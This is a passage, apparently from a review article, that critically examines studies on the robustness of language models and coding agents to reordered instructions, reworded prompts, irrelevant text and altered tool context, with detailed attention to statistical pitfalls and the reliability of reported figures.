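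Tasks from the same repository may share code and quirks, so for its overall results, *RealSWE* reverses signs for whole repositories at a time. This is more cautious, but it needs enough repositories. With only five, there are 32 ways to assign signs, and even if all five show a drop, the test cannot give a probability below 2/32, or 6.3%.

Testing many perturbations also raises the chance of a false positive. If a study makes 20 comparisons and none of the perturbations has an effect, one comparison will on average still pass the 5% standard. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring the smallest probability to be below 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest to be below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a comparison fails. In *Thinking-in-Bets*, 25 of 85 main comparisons passed after the correction.

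The same caution applies to a search for fragile tasks. Mahmud and colleagues made 432 comparisons, each of one agent on one task, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 14 of them. If every interval had a 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero, chance alone would have produced about 22 such results. The true risk is lower for tasks that an agent nearly always passes, so some of the 14 differences may be real, but testers would need fresh runs to tell which.

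### These tasks or tasks in general

A study of 28 tasks can test whether the perturbation lowers the agent's pass rate on those tasks, and whether it would lower the pass rate on similar tasks the agent has never tried. The claim about untried tasks needs stronger evidence, because a different choice of tasks might have given a different answer.

A perturbation might have no effect on 24 tasks and lower the pass rate on four others from 80% to 30%, for an average drop of 7.1 points. With 20 runs per condition on each task, the 95% interval based only on variation between runs is about 2 to 12 points, so the testers can be fairly confident that the agent does worse on these 28 tasks. But the drop comes entirely from four tasks, and another sample of 28 might contain one such task or eight. Including the variation between tasks widens the interval, which then runs from a gain of about 1 point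 to a loss of 15.

Mahmud and colleagues make only the narrower claim. Their bootstrap, which simulates many repetitions of the experiment from the observed results, redraws the runs within each task but always keeps the same tasks. This matters because three tasks account for about two-thirds of their largest mean drop. To make the broader claim, they would have needed to redraw the tasks too, and preferably whole repositories. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such comparisons, including for questions that come in related groups.

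Researchers who want to generalise have to choose between more runs and more tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that repeated runs typically add more noise than the choice of questions, which favours averaging over several runs. But those comparisons were between models, and a perturbation that badly affects only a few tasks could make the choice of tasks the larger source of noise. If the number of runs is fixed and new tasks are easy to prepare, the earlier argument about variants applies to tasks too, because a run on a new task samples both sources of noise and repeating an old task samples only the noise between runs.

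### Points, percentages and worst cases

Even a clearly real drop can look large or small depending on whether testers report it in percentage points or relative to the clean pass rate. Some studies instead report a worst-case pass rate, the share of tasks where the agent passes all of several variants.

These measures can disagree about which agent is more robust. Here are two invented agents, each tested on 100 tasks with five variants per task:

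| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass rate | 90% | 50% | A |
| Average perturbed pass rate | 80% | 43% | A |
| Degradation | 10 points | 7 points | B |
| Relative degradation | 11% | 14% | A |
| Worst-case pass rate | 35% | 40% | B |

Agent B loses fewer points partly because it started with fewer. It also does better in the worst case, because it tends to fail the same tasks across variants, while Agent A fails different tasks under different variants. Agent A is still the better choice for untidy repositories because it solves nearly twice as many perturbed tasks. Degradation measures how sensitive an agent is to the change, so a report of it should always include the two pass rates used to calculate it.

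The worst-case measure comes from research on models that write a single function. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) made more than 30 kinds of change to short Python problems, such as adding typing errors to the description or changing the style of the function name. They drew five random variants for each kind of change and counted a problem as solved only if the model's code was correct for all five. Robust Pass is the share of problems solved by this standard, and Robust Drop is the relative fall from the ordinary pass rate to Robust Pass. Robust Relative is the share of problems whose outcome changes in either direction, so it also counts problems that the model fails in their original form but solves in at least one variant.

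Their results show how much the choice matters. The scores below are for changes to the problem description, where a model had to succeed on five variants of each of ten kinds of change:

| Model | Ordinary pass rate | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 16B | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| CodeGen 2B | 23.2% | 12.2% | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | 11.0% |

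Each model comes first on one of the three robustness measures. GPT-J, an early open model, has the fewest changed outcomes largely because it fails most problems with or without the changes. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three measures.

### Why worst-case scores fall by chance

Wang and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next token, so that rerunning a problem would give the same answer. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) does the same and adds a less strict measure, which requires success on only some of the variants. Agents' results vary even at temperature zero, so fixing the token choice does not remove chance, and each extra variant is another opportunity to fail by bad luck.

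If an agent has the same chance of success on every variant, its chance of passing all of them falls quickly as their number grows:

| Number of variants | Agent with an 80% chance on each | Agent with a 95% chance on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% |

None of these declines involves a harmful perturbation, and twenty copies of the clean task would give the same figures. Worst-case scores are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of variants.

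Real agents show the same pattern. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had an average pass rate of 34.4% on unaltered tasks but solved only 15.5% of them in all five attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them all five times. Instead, the agent could solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2026) tested a system that translates C programs to Rust. They altered the C code in 51 ways that preserved its behaviour and repeatedly drew random sets of 20 conditions. When the system could check and repair its own output, its average success over a set was essentially the same as on unaltered code, but its worst-case success was far lower and its best-case success higher. Because the model's output was random,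 some of that spread would also have appeared over 20 sets of runs on unaltered code.

The right comparison for a worst-case score is the same score on repeated clean runs. Suppose an agent passes 80% of single clean runs but passes all five variants on only 25% of tasks, an apparent drop of 55 points. If it passes all five of five clean runs on only 33% of tasks, 47 of those points come from requiring five successes instead of one. The perturbation can account for at most the remaining 8 points, and testers still have to check whether that difference is larger than chance would produce.

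## Do the order and wording of instructions change the outcome?

Moving an instruction or replacing a word with a synonym is about the mildest change a tester can make, but models answering a single prompt have done noticeably worse after such changes, particularly models from 2023 and 2024. There is much less evidence for agents working in repositories. The closest study moved one line around inside an instruction file and detected no effect.

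### Premises out of order

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models logic problems made of facts and rules. If A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, then C is true, whatever order the three statements come in. Each problem required 4 to 12 rules to solve, and an answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid.

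Each problem appeared with its rules in five orders. The forward order lists the rules in the order the proof uses them, and the backward order reverses that list. The other three are shuffled orders between these two, graded by Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of rules that are in proof order minus the number that are not, divided by the total number of pairs. If the proof uses rules 1, 2 and 3 and the prompt lists them as 2, 1, 3, two pairs are in proof order and one is not, so tau is 1/3.

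The models solved these shares of 200 problems that each needed 12 rules:

| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (tau = 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| Tau = 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Tau = 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Tau = −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Backward (tau = −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

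Every model did best with the forward order. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the list moved further from that order, losing 30.5 points in all. GPT-4-turbo did worst on a partly shuffled list and better on the exact reverse, which suits a proof built backward from the conclusion. The models tended to apply rules in the order they appeared in the prompt, and when a rule's condition was not yet established, they often made up the missing fact and continued.

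The order of the needed rules mattered far more than their position in the prompt. With ten irrelevant rules added, PaLM 2-L solved 35.0% to 36.5% of the problems when the 12 needed rules were in forward order, whether they came at the beginning, middle or end. When the needed rules were shuffled, it solved 16.0% to 19.5%.

The same study introduced R-GSM, a set of 220 school arithmetic problems, each in its original form and with its sentences reordered. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 of them on the way home, pays for something with half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He has 20 bills, or $400, after paying, and tripling that gives $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. In the reordered version, the sentence about the lost bills comes just before the question, but it still places the loss on the way home, so the answer doesn't change. All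 four models solved the original and failed the reordered version. One model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got 290.

Over the whole set, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. Those drops are probably larger than a random reordering would cause, because the researchers wrote the new versions with help from a program that tried one order after another until a model failed. They used that order if it didn't change the answer. The reordered problems are also harder for people, who have to notice that the last event described happened near the start of the story.

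Chen and colleagues suggest three possible causes without testing them: the design of models that produce text from left to right, the objectives used in training, and the mix of training texts. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) offers some support for the first. When small models were trained to recall lists, a left-to-right model recalled the first items best, but T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. This support is indirect because recalling the start of a list is a different skill from following a chain of rules.

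All four models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. A newer model that reasons at length before answering can put the premises in order first, and an agent has more opportunities to do so because it chooses which files to open and when. The three instructions in the timeout example also don't build on one another, so these results give little reason to expect that reordering them would matter. The results are more relevant to a bug report that describes events out of sequence.

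### Early and late instructions in a list

Instructions that don't depend on one another can still interfere with one another. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave six models writing tasks with seven constraints each, such as a length limit, a required language or a rule about punctuation. They measured how often models obeyed each kind of constraint and used those rates to arrange the constraints in 12 orders, ranging from hardest first to easiest first. With 200 tasks, ten sets of constraints per task and 12 orders per set, there were 24,000 prompts.

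Most of the models did best with the hardest constraints first. Llama 3 8B followed 61.0% of constraints in that order and 53.3% with the easiest first, although it rarely followed all seven in either case (3.5% and 2.0% of answers). Putting the hardest first raised compliance with the language rule from 28.2% to 67.1%, but lowered compliance with content rules, which were among the easiest, from 81.2% to 74.6%. These changes suggest that placing a constraint later reduces compliance, but position can't be the whole explanation, because formatting rules were also easy and compliance with them rose as they moved towards the end.

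The order of the constraints mattered more when they arrived one message at a time and the researchers graded only the final answer. Changing the order then changed scores by about 10 points for the models generally and about 25 for the two Llama 3 models. A developer who adds requirements during a session is in a similar position, because each new request can lead the agent to undo work it did for an earlier one.

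Other work finds that position matters little in short lists. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent link between an instruction's position and whether models followed it. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that the effect of position depends on the list's length. With few instructions, models break early and late ones about equally often. At 150 to 200, they break late ones noticeably more often, and at extreme numbers the errors spread evenly again. The best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions, and when given many instructions, the models failed mostly by leaving some out.

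A bug report with three instructions is at the short end of that range, where their position is least likely to matter. If the agent also receives a system prompt and a long instruction file, its instructions may be nearer the long end.

### One line moved through an instruction file

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested the effect of an instruction's position by running Claude Code on five kinds of coding task in a web application template. A 250-line `CLAUDE.md` included an instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan placed that instruction at five points in the file and ran 50 sessions for each. In another 50 sessions with no instruction file, the agent wrote 524 functions and never added the comment, so the compliance in the other sessions must have come from the file.

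| Line of the instruction | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

Differences this small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.83), but a modest advantage at the top of the file is still possible. The gap between the top and bottom of the file was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so a true gap of nearly 12 points would fit the data. McMillan's conclusion that the data rule out position effects above about 6 points is therefore too strong. The true gap is probably smaller than the observed one, though, because the observed gap was the largest of ten comparisons.

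The task made a much larger difference. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard page and to 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also declined within sessions. Each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds of the comment by 5.6% on average, though the decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed the decline only when analysing the data and wants others to replicate the finding. If it holds up, a perturbation that makes an agent write more code could reduce compliance even if the agent reads every instruction correctly.

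McMillan scored only the comment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent completed its tasks. McMillan also moved only a single, very simple line. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) finds that compliance with individual instructions is strongly bimodal, clustering near two levels instead of around one average. Position can have little effect on an instruction that agents almost always or almost never follow. Agents followed the `// @tracked` line about two-thirds of the time, so it was well suited to revealing an effect, but other instructions may behave differently.

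### Rewording compared with reordering

Testers can also keep the order and change the words. For example, "The first request gives up immediately" could become "The initial request times out at once." *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compares rewording, by paraphrase or synonym, with changes of presentation, which reorder sentences, alter the formatting or add an irrelevant sentence. All five kinds of change are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged.

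Zhang and Guo tested ten models on arithmetic, harder mathematics and questions that require combining several documents. Each model either wrote out its reasoning or used ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions. For every altered question, they checked whether the final answer differed from the same system's answer to the original. This measures consistency rather than success, because a change from a wrong answer to the right one also counts against the system.

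Zhang and Guo compared rewording with changes in presentation, matched for size of edit, and found that rewording changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and setup. The size of the gap is much less certain. It shrinks to 11.1 points without the Qwen models, and on a new model that they had held back, it was only about 1 point in the conditions where they expected it to be most reliable. When a different model judged a sample of the answers again, rewording had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations.

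Part of the gap may also come from bad paraphrases. A small 3-billion-parameter model wrote most of them and another small model checked them, whereas a fixed program reordered the sentences. If some paraphrases changed the question, a different answer was the right response. Zhang and Guo also don't report reruns of the original questions, so we can't tell how many of the changed answers would have changed anyway. They average reordering with formatting and irrelevant text, and give no separate figure for order.

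In their records of 1,800 runs, rewording usually left the first action unchanged, but from the second step onwards the written reasoning drifted further from the original than it did after a change in presentation. Comparing only final answers would not reveal this drift. A coding agent might likewise begin with the same search after a paraphrase and then take a different route.

### Noisy descriptions and a warning about them

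In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of noise to docstrings, the short descriptions of what a function should do. The noise included swapped letters, synonyms, changed word endings and translation into another language and back. Two open models of about 7 billion parameters then wrote the functions, either directly or after a passage of pseudocode (an outline of the program in ordinary language).

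The type of noise that changed the pass rate most depended on whether the model wrote code directly or wrote pseudocode first. With direct coding, replacing words with synonyms had the largest effect, changing the pass rate by an average of 16.3% of its original value, and swapping adjacent letters changed it by 15.8%. With pseudocode first, changing word endings, such as "returned" for "returns", had the largest effect at 22.1%, and translation had the smallest at 6.4%. Zhang and Guo's division between wording and presentation therefore doesn't fit these results well, since a typo that leaves the meaning intact can change the pass rate about as much as a synonym.

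These averages count a gain the same as a loss, so they overstate the effect when pass rates are low. DeepSeek-Coder, one of the two models, solved 7.4% of 298 problems from one benchmark on its first attempt, or about 22. Solving two more or two fewer by chance would count as a 9% change.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a warning that the docstring might contain noise. It listed the likely kinds and told the model to work out the intended behaviour regardless. Results became more stable overall, and direct code writing benefited more consistently than writing pseudocode first. But the warning also helped when there was no noise. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code directly for clean problems from a benchmark of difficult Python tasks, the warning raised its first-attempt success rate from 26.2% to 32.4%. The researchers attributed this to the more explicit instructions.

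A warning can raise scores without making a model less sensitive to noise. If it lifts the clean pass rate from 26% to 32% and the noisy one from 20% to 26%, noise still lowers the pass rate by 6 points. But the relative loss falls from 23% to 19%, which looks like an improvement in robustness. Testers need the clean and noisy pass rates, both with and without the warning, to tell whether it reduces the effect of noise or simply improves the prompt.

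### The missing experiment in repositories

Only McMillan's experiment tested how an instruction's position affects an agent working in a real repository. The other experiments above that varied order or wording scored single answers or short runs on self-contained questions. *RealSWE* comes closest to testing wording in repositories, but its realistic requests differed from the original issue texts in information as well as style. No study appears to have shuffled the instructions in repository tasks and measured how often agents still fix the bug.

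A test of instruction order would use tasks with several independent instructions. Testers would shuffle the instructions randomly for each perturbed run, balancing the orders so that each instruction appears equally often in every position, and would do the same number of runs with the original order. To detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%, they would need about 1,100 runs per condition, such as 20 runs on each of 55 tasks.

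A test of order alone would also have to keep the instructions in the same message. According to Xu and Wu, Claude Code inserts `CLAUDE.md` directly after the system prompt, with a note that its instructions override default behaviour. Moving a line from the bug report into that file would change the line's authority as well as its position.

The pass rate alone could miss the effect. If agents in the timeout example skipped writing their own test more often when the instruction to write one came last, only checking each instruction separately would reveal it.

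Testers could also reorder the bug report itself, as R-GSM does with arithmetic problems, by describing an early event last while keeping the words that show when it happened. If the pass rate fell, the agent might have misread the report, or the new order might have made the report harder for anyone to follow. Giving both versions to human programmers would help testers distinguish between these explanations.

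## Does irrelevant text in instructions and documents lower success?

In 2023, adding one irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem was enough to mislead language models. Agents also do worse when testers perturb their instructions and documents, but the main studies mix irrelevant text with missing and false information, and none tested agents on repository repair.

### Arithmetic with one sentence too many

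Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one sentence to each of 100 arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father with Jessica's age twenty years ago, which does not affect the answer.

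The researchers varied the added sentence's topic, whether its names overlapped with those in the problem, and whether its numbers were of similar size. This produced GSM-IC, a set of 58,052 altered problems, or about 580 for each original. Two OpenAI models solved most of the originals with the better prompts, but they solved at most 18% of those problems consistently, whichever sentence was added. By this measure, a model could ignore nearly all the sentences added to a problem and still fail it. When the researchers drew 20 answers per problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time, so the models could usually find the answer but didn't do so reliably.

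Overlap in wording between the added text and the original problem affected results, but the size of the added numbers made little difference. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information helped, as did including an irrelevant sentence in the prompt's worked example.

The GSM-NoOp set in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) adds a clause that seems relevant to the problem but does not affect the solution. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models tested, which included OpenAI's o1-preview. Providing worked examples with similar clauses did not fix this, in contrast to the earlier result. But any reader might try to use a clause written to look relevant, so this is a more demanding test than adding a stray fact about someone's father.

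Those models are now several generations old. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems from diagrams of the reasoning steps so that they could control exactly how much distraction each problem contained. Irrelevant facts still affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved results, even on problems unlike the training problems, so the models' weakness seems to come partly from their training data.

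### How AgentPerturb alters a task

*AgentPerturb* takes the question to agents. Xu and colleagues used two benchmarks: APEX-Agents, with professional tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, with long tasks that span several software applications. They altered one of four sources of information at a time, in one of three ways. Their instructions for generating the changes ask for edits like these:

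| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | An essential fact or the required answer format | At least 300 words of backstory, a repeated requirement or a digression | A typo or a miswritten tool name |
| Procedure | An essential step or the tool it needs | At least 300 words of unrelated tutorials, or correct steps buried in digressions | A tool name in the wrong style, or the wrong numbering convention |
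| Carried-over context | A confirmed fact, such as a file path | Small talk, unrelated threads or finished side tasks | A misspelt name or path |
| Tool descriptions | A necessary tool or input field | Three to six fake or near-duplicate tools | A misspelt name or a changed convention |

A language model picks a suitable source and type of change for the task. A model then writes the edit in the original writer's voice. The edit must keep the task's figures, dates and expected answer, and must not use words such as "fake" or "trap" that would reveal the test. A separate model checks that only the chosen source has changed, the goal is the same, at least one route to the answer remains, and the task still runs. If the edit fails any check, the system discards it and generates another.

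These checks depend heavily on language models' judgement. If the checking model accepts a task that has become impossible, the agent's failure looks like a lack of robustness. It is also unclear what the first step could have excluded, because every task ended up with all 12 kinds of change.

The labels are broader than they sound. A fake tool is more than irrelevant text, because an agent that tries to use it will get an error. In the table, the instructions for "incorrect" edits mostly call for spelling and naming errors rather than false information. Some actual edits went further, including one that pointed the agent to an internal policy note when it should have consulted earlier legal filings.

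APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversation, so a model generated one for the carried-over context and then altered it. It is unclear whether the clean runs included the unaltered conversation. If they did not, the measured drop includes the effect of adding a conversation as well as the effect of altering it.

### Ten models on two benchmarks

Xu and colleagues ran ten models in the same scaffold, OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each model attempted 25 clean tasks and 300 altered ones on each benchmark, once per task. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon scores each task as pass or fail.

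| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
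| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

The average relative loss is larger on Toolathlon (26.4%) than on APEX-Agents (21.8%), but the average loss in percentage points is larger on APEX-Agents (15.3 versus 6.6). The relative losses are calculated from the averaged scores. Averaging each model's relative loss instead raises the Toolathlon figure to about 30%, because some of the weakest models lost the largest share of their small scores.

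All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. If the changes had no effect, all ten scores would drop on a given benchmark only about once in a thousand tries, so the changes, taken together, almost certainly lowered the scores.

The results for single models are much less reliable. With one run on each of 25 tasks, chance gives a clean score a standard error of up to about 9 points, though the error is smaller if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others. The altered score varies less by chance because it is based on 300 runs. On Toolathlon, each task is worth 4 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's loss of 4.3 points is equivalent to about one task in the clean run. Its clean score of 34.0 is also odd, because 25 tasks marked pass or fail can give 32 or 36 but nothing in between.

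DeepSeek-V4-Flash's apparent loss on Toolathlon could be due to luck in the clean run. The model passed seven clean tasks, which have 84 altered versions between them. Xu and colleagues count 20 failures among those versions, which leaves about 64 passes, or 76%. Its overall score of 21.4% also implies 64 passes, so it passed almost none of the altered versions of the other 18 tasks. If it could also solve the seven clean tasks only 76% of the time, it would still have up to a 15% chance of passing all seven in one run each. Its 41-point fall on APEX-Agents is far too large to explain this way.

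Xu and colleagues also report only 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks, those for which the clean run and all 12 altered runs finished within their computing budget. This selection may under-represent tasks on which agents take long detours, where irrelevant text might lower success most.

### Which changes hurt most

On APEX-Agents, altered procedures did more harm than changes to any other source, and redundant information did more harm than missing or incorrect information. On Toolathlon, changes to the user's request did the most harm, and missing information was the most harmful type of change. Requests with missing information accounted for much of the loss on Toolathlon, while the harm on APEX-Agents was spread over several combinations of source and type.

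This breakdown covers only five of the ten models: the two DeepSeek models, the two Kimi models and Qwen3.8-Max. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max account for more than four-fifths of the five models' combined loss. The finding that redundant text is the most harmful type may therefore describe those two models more than agents in general. Kimi-K3 lost only one point in total, so it can have had very little effect on that finding.

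Removing needed information is a different test from adding irrelevant text. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The buyer's shares trade at 17.1 times earnings, and the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for a target that earns $466 million. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The testers deleted the 17.1 from the plan in the earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure and reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million.

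That agent had to notice missing information and supply it, whereas an agent given the login paragraph in the timeout example has everything it needs and must ignore that paragraph. Only four of the 12 kinds of change add redundant material, so neither 21.8% nor 26.4% measures the effect of irrelevant text.

Even redundant edits can be harmful. In the coding examples that Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their scheme, a redundant procedure leaves an obsolete review process beside the current one, so the agent must choose between two sets of rules. Their redundant request includes an earlier deployment request after a change of topic, and an agent could reasonably carry that out too.

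### Robustness and general ability

Xu and colleagues compared each model's relative loss with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The three highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3, lost on average less than half as much as the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by a single point on the index, yet they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents.

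Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion. The index scores are also the best published for each model family and may come from different settings than the researchers used. The researchers found almost no relation between the models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks, and concluded that testers should measure robustness in the setting where they will use the agent. That is sensible advice, but noise in the clean scores would also weaken the relation between the rankings, so the result is weak evidence that robustness itself differs so much between settings.

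### Long runs and unspoken doubts

For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the researchers also measured how much text the agent processed. Successful runs on altered tasks used 73% more tokens on average than successful clean runs, and the number of successes per million tokens fell by 44%. Median token use hardly changed, so a few very long runs produced most of the increase. In some of them, the agent kept repeating similar steps.

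Redundant text did not usually make runs longer. Across 90 pairs of runs, the agent in the median pair made 7% fewer tool calls with redundant material than without it, although the middle half of the pairs ranged from 44% fewer to 43% more. The rise in average cost came mainly from other changes. Successful runs were most expensive when tool descriptions were incorrect, because agents kept guessing how to call tools. A few unusual runs could shift the clean average in this comparison, since Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on only 16 clean tasks in APEX-Agents and four in Toolathlon.

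The researchers then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two others it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. It never suspected that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Because the researchers read only failures, these counts would exclude a run in which the agent spotted a false file path, looked up the right one and finished the task.

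Xu and colleagues describe the 30 runs as the complete set of such failures, with 20 from Toolathlon and 10 from APEX-Agents. The APEX-Agents count is hard to reconcile with the model's scores, which fell from 88.0 to 47.0 over 300 altered tasks, a loss of credit equal to about 120 complete failures. Many of the altered runs may have earned partial credit and so not counted as failures, but then the audit leaves out most of the lost credit it was meant to explain. The 30 runs also cover only 13 tasks and mix all three types of change, even though an agent distracted by 300 words of backstory has no corrupted value to question.

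### Repetition and padding in customer service

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on customer-service tasks and on questions that require searching several documents, with four runs per task. They disturbed either the user's messages or the output of the agent's tools. Success fell by 20.8% on average, and disturbed tool output did more harm than disturbed messages. Redundant tool output was among the milder problems. In the retail tasks, it lowered average success from 72% to 65%, while tools that failed to respond lowered it to 32%.

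These figures are closer to a worst case than to an average. A language model wrote the disturbances, using instructions that the researchers had tuned to hurt the performance of one strong model, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They used the same instructions for every model tested. The disturbances may therefore be more harmful than ordinary clutter.

Averaging the detailed results for redundant text in the user's messages gives these success rates:

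| Type of task | Clean | With redundant text |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| In-store services | 54.7% | 44.5% |
| Retail | 72.3% | 64.0% |
| Delivery | 38.0% | 41.8% |

With redundant text, success rose in the delivery tasks for 13 of 17 model configurations, but the clean scores used for comparison are doubtful. Wang and colleagues give separate tables for disturbed messages and disturbed tools, and most models' clean delivery scores differ between the two. Qwen3-Max, for example, has a clean score of 27.0% in one and 47.5% in the other. For the 15 configurations in both tables, success with redundant text is about 4 points higher than the first set of clean scores and about 6 points lower than the second.

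Other entries look like copying errors. In the airline tasks, 15 of 16 scores for redundant tool output are identical to the scores for redundant messages, although these were supposed to be different experiments. In the in-store tasks, all 16 scores for redundant tool output are identical to the clean scores. The airline scores for disturbed messages also appear to come from only 12 tasks, because each is a rounded multiple of 1/48, as four runs of 12 tasks would produce. The pattern of losses may well be right, but the detailed figures are too unreliable to show how much redundant text lowers an agent's success.

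"Redundant" also has a narrower meaning here. In the published example, a passenger asks how many suitcases are allowed, then repeats the question in slightly different words. The example of redundant tool output adds a time zone, a log number and other technical fields to a flight reservation. Neither resembles a paragraph about a separate login bug. A message that also asks about meals and aisle seats comes closer, but Wang and colleagues class it as topic drift, and it gives the agent extra questions to answer.

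Models that reasoned at length before acting were generally no more robust. Wang and colleagues found that they often treated noise as meaningful and built an explanation around it. They also found that disturbances did the most harm in the middle of a run. They suggest that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but tends to trust new information in between. If coding agents behave the same way, an irrelevant document may do more damage when an agent opens it halfway through its work than when it comes with the bug report.

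### Distractors bundled with other changes

*ReliabilityBench* provides weaker evidence on this question than its main result suggests. It tests two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking meetings and handling returns. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with requests altered at the stronger of two levels, a difference of 14 runs out of 160.

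At the lighter level, the requests contained synonyms, different date formats and reordered constraints. The stronger level added irrelevant information, paraphrases, and corrections that the user makes partway through the task. Most of the fall occurred at the lighter level, which had no irrelevant text. The experiment didn't test irrelevant text alone, so the remaining loss could come from any of the three additions.

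### Implications for bug reports

The early finding about shared wording may be the most useful clue for coding agents. The effect of irrelevant sentences on the arithmetic models depended on how much their wording overlapped with the problem, and Luo and colleagues found that gpt-5-mini lost more accuracy to documents on the same topic than to unrelated ones. The login paragraph shares few words with the timeout report, so a paragraph about a different timeout, such as how long a user stays logged in, would be a harder test. Agents often search a repository for words from the report, so "timeout" could lead them to the session code, as planted decoy code can.

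Such a paragraph would still need a note that another team is handling the session problem. Testers would also have to check which files the agent opened and changed. An agent that fixed `retry_timeout` but also altered the session limit could pass both grading tests, even though the irrelevant text had led it to make an unwanted change.

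## Do decoys and rewritten code throw agents off?

Three studies from 2026 altered the code in real repositories. Agents lost about 2 percentage points on average in one study and 17 in another, and the third detected no loss. The studies made very different changes, so their results conflict less than these figures suggest.

| | Mahmud and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Drăgoi |
|---|---|---|---|
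| Changes | Small rewrites and planted dead code | Hidden imports, lookalike files, constants moved to other files | New names, rewritten control flow, reordered methods |
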